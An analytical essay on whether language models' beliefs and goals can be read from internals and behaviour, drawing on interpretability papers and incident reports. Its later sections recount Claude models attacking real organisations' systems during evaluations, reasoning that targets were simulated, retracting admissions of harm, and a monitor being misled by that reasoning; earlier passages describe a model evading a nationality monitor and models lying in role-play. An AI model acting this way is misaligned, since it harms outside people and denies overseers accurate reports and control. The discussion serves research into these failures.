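One way to identify a network's concepts would be to work out its whole algorithm and see which distinctions the algorithm needs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation of a network's algorithm meets the usual standards. They used a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two inputs and two middle layers of three neurons each. It computed exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

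Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They then found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to interpret each of its neurons as a logical operation, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

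When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the network's middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

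Among these explanations, different interpretations of one circuit conflict more directly than different circuits do, because a circuit that works in isolation may do little in the intact network. Like one of Shagrir's gates, a neuron with three levels of activity may compute AND or OR, depending on which levels we count as 1. But everyone agrees that the whole network computes exclusive or. Two people can reach the same belief by different steps, so having thousands of explanations for the steps doesn't mean having thousands of candidates for the belief.

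Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about a popular kind of test in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Suppose a model reads "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and predicts "Juana". One hypothesis is that it first computes whether the giver was named first or second, and then predicts the other name. To test this, researchers run the model on a sentence in which the giver was named first, and copy the activations that supposedly record this into the run about Juana and Kristi. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now predict "Kristi".

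To find the relevant activations, researchers use a map that rearranges all the activations at a layer, so that one portion of the result stands for each step in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can.
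2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the right answers to the task.

The second assumption means that a sufficiently complicated map can identify exactly which input the network received. The third means that the map can always find activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The map can therefore perform the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. This argument resembles the claim that everything computes everything, but it is more constrained because it concerns a test that researchers actually use.

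Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They took untrained language models with random settings and trained non-linear maps until the models passed the test about names 100 per cent of the time. Smaller models that had finished training but never learned the task could also match the algorithm, though less accurately. But the map performed badly when tested on names that had not been used to train it. A map that had captured how a model really works should also work for new names.

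The same danger applies to truth probes. If the sentence "Paris is in France" can be recovered from a model's activations, a probe that encoded geographical facts could classify it as true, even if the model itself could not distinguish true sentences from false ones.

Allowing only linear maps would narrow down the possible explanations. Sutter and colleagues' proof would no longer apply, and their linear maps tracked the models' actual performance during training much more closely than their non-linear ones did. But more than one algorithm could still pass, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any part out. We could also require it to work on new inputs, and count two explanations as the same if they differ only in what they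 call 0 and 1. Each of these steps would eliminate some rivals, but neither group proves that any combination of them leaves exactly one explanation.

The preference for linear maps resembles Lewis's preference for natural properties, since both rule out gerrymandered interpretations that otherwise fit. The preference for linear maps is better justified in one respect, because a network's later layers can easily use a distinction that a linear map can find. Without such a preference, an unrestricted map provides the sort of rule that makes an inference to the best explanation inconclusive, whether the evidence is internal or behavioural. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their inclination towards linear maps.

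### Belief or acceptance?

A probe could identify the right proposition without showing whether the model believes it. Friedman and Duede make this point using Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. Suppose a couple ask a model to plan their outdoor wedding on the assumption that it will rain, and the model books a marquee and moves the photographs indoors. Its states might be consistent with one another and guide everything it writes about the wedding, and a probe might classify "it will rain" as true, but the model may only be accepting that it will rain.

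Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, from acceptance, which depends on practical purposes. If the model believes that it will rain, it should say so when a neighbour asks whether to water the garden, and should change its mind when it sees a better forecast. If it only accepts this to plan the wedding, it needn't do either. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to detect such differences, and that nobody yet knows how to design training sentences that would help. A model's beliefs might also be fragmented, so that it believes different things in different contexts.

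They therefore want researchers to begin with what models do in many settings, varying the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They compare this with research on electric fish, which John Krakauer and colleagues described in 2017. Scientists had studied the fish by applying electrical signals to their whole bodies. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals. Applying narrow signals revealed a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

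This is a good argument against relying on a probe that researchers have tested in only one setting. But behaviour across settings is also ambiguous, because changing the stakes can change what someone does without changing what they believe. Suppose that a marquee costs 1 and that wet guests would be a loss of 10. A planner who believes there is a 30 per cent chance of rain will book the marquee, since the expected loss without it is 3. If wet guests were a loss of only 2, the expected loss would fall to 0.6 and the planner wouldn't book, despite having the same belief. An observer might wrongly conclude that the planner had only accepted that it would rain, rather than believed it.

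A probe could help distinguish belief from acceptance. If its reading for "it will rain" stays the same when the stakes change, while the model's plans differ, that is some evidence of a stable belief. If the reading changes with the stakes even though the forecast doesn't, acceptance is more likely. Researchers would first have to check that the probe works in both settings. This approach is compatible with Friedman and Duede's proposal to combine internal methods with tests of behaviour, though they expect the internal methods to play the smaller part. They acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

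### Translating activity into text

Newer tools produce descriptions instead of labels. In December 2025, Anthropic presented activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. Researchers can ask them open questions, so they do not need a separate probe for every proposition. The answers might also name attitudes, by describing something as a goal or an assumption. This comes closer to Chalmers's thought log than any ordinary probe.

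A rough translation of a model's activity can be good enough for monitoring the model. If a tool translates some activations as the model assuming it will rain, and altering those activations changes the model's plans, researchers have learned something useful even if "assuming" isn't quite the right word. It is harder to use the translation as evidence of exactly what the model believes. The translator has a great deal of knowledge of its own, so it might recover a sentence from the activations and then add, from that knowledge, that the sentence is false. It also has to produce human words, and whether it described the Othello network's discs as "black" or "mine" would presumably depend on how its trainers had described such things.

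Researchers can guard against some of this. They could teach a model an invented fact that the translator has no other way of knowing, then ask the translator about it. They could also check whether the translator's reports predict what the model will do in new settings, including after an intervention. Passing such tests would give more reason to trust a translator than plausible sentences alone. But two translators might both pass even if one reports that the model believes it will rain and the other reports that the model accepts this for the sake of the wedding. To choose between them, researchers would need to find a setting in which belief and acceptance lead to different behaviour or internal activity.

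## Can a language model's goals be read from its conduct?

If a dog watches someone drop a sausage behind the sofa and then goes there, its owner can infer from that one movement that it believes the sausage is there, because she already knows that dogs want sausages. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes desires, beliefs and actions as a triad in which an observer who knows two can often work out the third, but with a language model, an observer often knows only the actions.

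Developers adjust a language model until it predicts text well, so predicting text well is one possible goal. But a model's goals could differ from the standard its developers used to train it. Natural selection favoured animals that left many descendants, yet a dog doesn't seem to think about descendants when it looks for food.

A language model's beliefs are also hard to determine, because a small change in its instructions can alter them. If the model only converses, observers have only its words as evidence. The best evidence that a person lied is often that he acted on something he had denied. When a chatbot contradicts itself, observers have two conflicting statements but no action to help them judge which one it believes.

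### When is a false answer a lie?

A liar says something she believes is false, usually to make someone else believe it. So an observer who is unsure of a model's beliefs and goals can't easily tell which of its false statements are lies.

Some misleading behaviour involves no intention to mislead. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play. It may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation looks better. The DeepMind paper discusses a similarly ambiguous case. A model was rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The model might have planned to fool the monitor, or it might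 only have acquired a habit of writing harshly about those applicants.

Role-play also makes a model's goals hard to read from its conduct. In one test, the instructions tell a model that it is a secret agent guarding classified documents and hiding a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and also described its own rigid posture and steady voice. It seems to have been writing a scene, and an actor who speaks false lines isn't lying to the audience. When the researchers told models in this test to stop role-playing, the models almost always dropped the character.

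The researchers got a different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. They then found it very hard to make Gemini say it was anything else. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They concluded that the first instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

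Asking the model the same question in another conversation may not settle such cases, because if instructions can change its beliefs, it may believe something different there. This is a serious problem for anyone building a lie detector, such as a probe, because testing the detector requires known lies. Researchers can try to train a particular belief into a model, but they then have to check whether the training worked. They can also look for a stated intention to deceive in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this can't identify deception that the model never puts into words.

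The researchers follow Dennett in not assuming that every such question has an answer. They give the example of someone who says he left his keycard at home. He might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or just on some flat surface, and there may be no fact about exactly which. This seems right about the keycard, but it is less plausible that there is no fact about whether Gemini believed it was Qwen or was only pretending, since belief and pretence lead to different behaviour when someone asks it to stop pretending.

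### From representations to actions

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), separate whether a model represents the world from whether it has beliefs and desires. They argue that models do represent the world by the standards of several rival theories. Models have internal states that carry information about the world, affect what the models write, support sensible reasoning, and partly mirror the structure of what they represent. Training selected these states in a way somewhat like evolution.

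A system could have such representations without wanting anything. Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and here Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence inconclusive. One encouraging result came from a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-3 tended to make more generous offers if it had already played the other role. But models can behave very differently when someone slightly rewords a request, which makes it hard to see them as pursuing a single goal.

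Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to this. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and the next wants to write a poem. Or the model might have one stable goal across all conversations, such as pleasing the user, and some of the inconsistency would come from it saying things it doesn't believe. The second reply needs independent evidence of the goal. Otherwise an observer could explain any contradiction as a lie and keep claiming that the model has stable beliefs.

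Agents that work for hours provide better evidence of goals than conversations do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines incidents in which each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and one included nearly 1,900 actions. The models tried other routes when one failed, and they pursued only the task they had been given. Bennett looked for this sort of pattern in animals. Observers can also compare an agent's actions with its words.

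Goldstein and Levinstein knew about coding agents and still had three doubts. The first is that users set an agent's goals. But employees often get their goals from a manager and still want to finish the job. The second is that agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones. This counts against lasting beliefs but not against beliefs that last a day, and an agent that keeps notes between sessions would be much like Otto. The third is harder to answer. An agent's behaviour depends on its original training, later adjustments, its developer's instructions and the user's request, and these may produce a mix of competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. A long run shows that an agent can stick to a task, but not what it would do if the task conflicted with something else it had learned to value.

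### Too many interpretations

More evidence of this kind might still not single out one set of beliefs and desires. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, raises this objection to Chalmers's proposed thought log. If interpretationists are right, and several incompatible sets of attitudes make equally good sense of an agent's behaviour and internal organisation, then the log has no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to record, and its contents will depend on the interpreter's choices. The paper concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify strict constraints on rationality or behaviour.

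An interpretationist can accept part of this. The log could include only what the best interpretations have in common. If an agent wants to finish its task under all of them, but also wants praise under only some, the log would include the desire to finish the task but not the desire for praise.

How much this would leave out depends on how many interpretations can't be ruled out. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed goals fit a person's behaviour perfectly, but the principle of charity excludes them. Similar constraints could narrow the interpretations of a model. It learned from human writing, which is some reason to expect it to reason in roughly human ways, and its developers know what they rewarded. But these constraints are weaker than the ones people apply to each other, because the same rewards could produce a model that wants to help or one that wants to seem helpful.

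Those two models would presumably act differently when they thought nobody was checking. If so, the choice between them is an ordinary unanswered question rather than a case of indeterminacy. If two interpretations agreed about everything the agent would ever do, anyone who only wanted to know whether the agent was safe to use could ignore the difference between them.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, take a more relaxed approach. They argue that if something converses coherently and seems to have a view of the world, attributing beliefs and desires to it is a reasonable default, which further evidence can overturn. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which you have exchanged letters with someone all your life. You would have concluded that this person had a mind without needing to meet them, and it would be arbitrary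 to change your view only because you learned that they were a machine. They don't extend this default to consciousness, where they recommend more caution.

Critics often reply that models fail at simple tasks. A model that solves difficult problems might miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so this failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make predictable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's.

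The default in favour of attributing minds is useful in practice. A programmer might say that a model *thinks* he is using one piece of software when he is using another, correct it, and get better results. But the default helps more with whether to attribute beliefs and desires than with which ones to attribute. "It made an honest mistake" and "it lied" are both everyday attributions, and the default gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

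### The network or the character

Even if a conversation clearly reveals a goal, the goal may belong either to the network that produces the text or to a character the network plays, as Macbeth wants the crown and the actor doesn't. Goldstein and Levinstein's two replies to instability roughly match these two views. One reply is that each conversation creates a new agent, in which case the goals belong to the characters and last only as long as they do. The other is that a single aim of pleasing the user lies behind every conversation, and that aim would belong to something all the characters share.

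| What researchers could do | If the goal belongs to the character | If the goal belongs to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Put a different character in the same situation | The goal changes | The goal remains, though the character may pursue it differently |
| Tell the model to drop the character | The goal goes too | The goal remains |
| Train the goal out of one character | Other characters may still have it | Other characters should lose it too |

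By the second test, the secret agent's goal of deceiving the President seems to belong to the character. But when the model stopped role-playing, it acted as the helpful assistant its developers had trained it to be, and that assistant could be another character that the network plays more often. Asking the model to drop the assistant too might only produce a third character.

The network and the character could also both have goals, as an actor may want good reviews whether he plays Macbeth or Macduff. In one widely used test, a model plays a trading program called Alpha, which can trade on a secret tip and then has to answer its boss's questions about the trade. If the model lies, Alpha may be trying to deceive the boss, while the network may be trying to give the researchers the story they seem to want. Both explanations predict the lie, but their predictions would differ if the setting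 looked real and nobody seemed to want a story.

The dagger in a stage production of Macbeth is harmless because it is a prop. But when an agent can act on real computers, its actions have effects whether the goal behind them belongs to the network or to a character it simulates.

### Did the models think it was an exercise?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to find information hidden in a fictional organisation's computers. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them, and they attacked the systems of real organisations. Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that these systems were part of the exercise.

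In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. It now thought that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and had recklessly put completing the task ahead of avoiding the harm they might do.

A sincere mistake and disregard for the evidence can lead to the same conduct, just as different combinations of belief and desire can explain the umbrella owner's behaviour. Suppose a model values finishing the exercise at 1. It might think there is a 5 per cent chance that its target is real and count harming a real target as a loss of 10. Or it might think there is a 40 per cent chance and count the harm as a loss of only 1.25. Either way, the expected loss is 0.5, which is less than the value of finishing,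 so the model carries on.

New evidence can distinguish between these two accounts if finishing is worth the same to the model whether or not the target is real. Suppose the model sees something that is five times as likely to appear on the real internet as in an exercise.

| | Chance the target is real | Loss if it is | Expected loss at first | Expected loss after the new evidence | Expected loss if certain |
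|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 10 |
| Little concern | 40% | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.25 |

A model that had made a sincere mistake would now stop. A model with little concern would continue until it was almost certain.

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind on Claude Mythos 5, the model whose conduct worried the company most. Researchers edited the evidence in the record of the run just before the model committed to a harmful plan, then let it continue from there many times. Adding signs that the target was real raised the proportion of runs in which the model wrote that the target was or might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model acted against outside systems in about 45 per cent of runs, with or without those signs. When researchers inserted a plain statement that the target was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model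 never carried out the original plan, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This is roughly what one would expect from a model with some, but not much, concern about real harm.

Other evidence suggests that its beliefs were biased as well. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said this about only 1 per cent. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the copies had not seen the instructions saying there was no internet access, since someone told that they are in a realistic exercise has a reason to interpret realistic details differently.

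Changes of mind that no new evidence explains are harder to excuse. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it committed to the plan, it said yes in up to 88 per cent of its answers, but this later fell almost to zero. The rate rose again to about 40 per cent after the software condensed the record of the run a second time. The model admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the researchers said they would be private, and in 13 per cent otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

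Part of the explanation may be what Anthropic calls a momentum effect, rather than a belief or desire. When researchers reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came just before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three turns since the reminder. This result fits Goldstein and Levinstein's picture of competing tendencies better than the picture of a model that weighs costs and benefits.

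The other models seem to have made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Evidence that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against it (69 per cent of the time without the evidence and 67 per cent with it). A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23 per cent, and a firmer message from the user stopped it altogether. So the model's conduct depended on whether it thought it had permission, but it had hardly examined that belief. When researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

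An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped after recognising a real company's name. Anthropic's July account described this as encouraging. But when researchers reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases. It never stopped when they replaced the real name with a fictional one, so the name did matter. In another experiment, they told the model that it could give up without penalty if its environment had failed, and it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its original target was unavailable. This suggests that it wanted to finish its task and saw no acceptable way to abandon it, and that it had no particular desire to attack anyone.

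Anthropic relied on four kinds of evidence: the models' written reasoning, their answers to questions, reruns with edited records, and tools that translate internal activity into text. It said it trusted the first two most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. This preference is odd, because taking the models' reasoning at face value had misled Anthropic in July. The reruns seem more informative, because they show what a model does as well as what it says when the evidence changes, although what the model had already done in the original run can still influence the rerun.

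The internal evidence was weak. In 19 per cent of the actions where Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, the translation tool indicated that they were real. The tool also sometimes described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing a justification at the time, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and said that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

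A separate incident supports the view that Mythos 5 was not just sincerely mistaken. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave the model internet access for a test. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation for the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often attacked even in situations where it said, if they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

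One could object that a model in a simulation is correct if it privately thinks nobody is real. In Anthropic's recreations, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. In all of these runs, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because the reasons models give for thinking they are in a simulation are often invalid.

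Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the original incident, and it made the same mistake as the company's July report. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it accepted the claim that everything was simulated and flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. It flagged about half when researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results.
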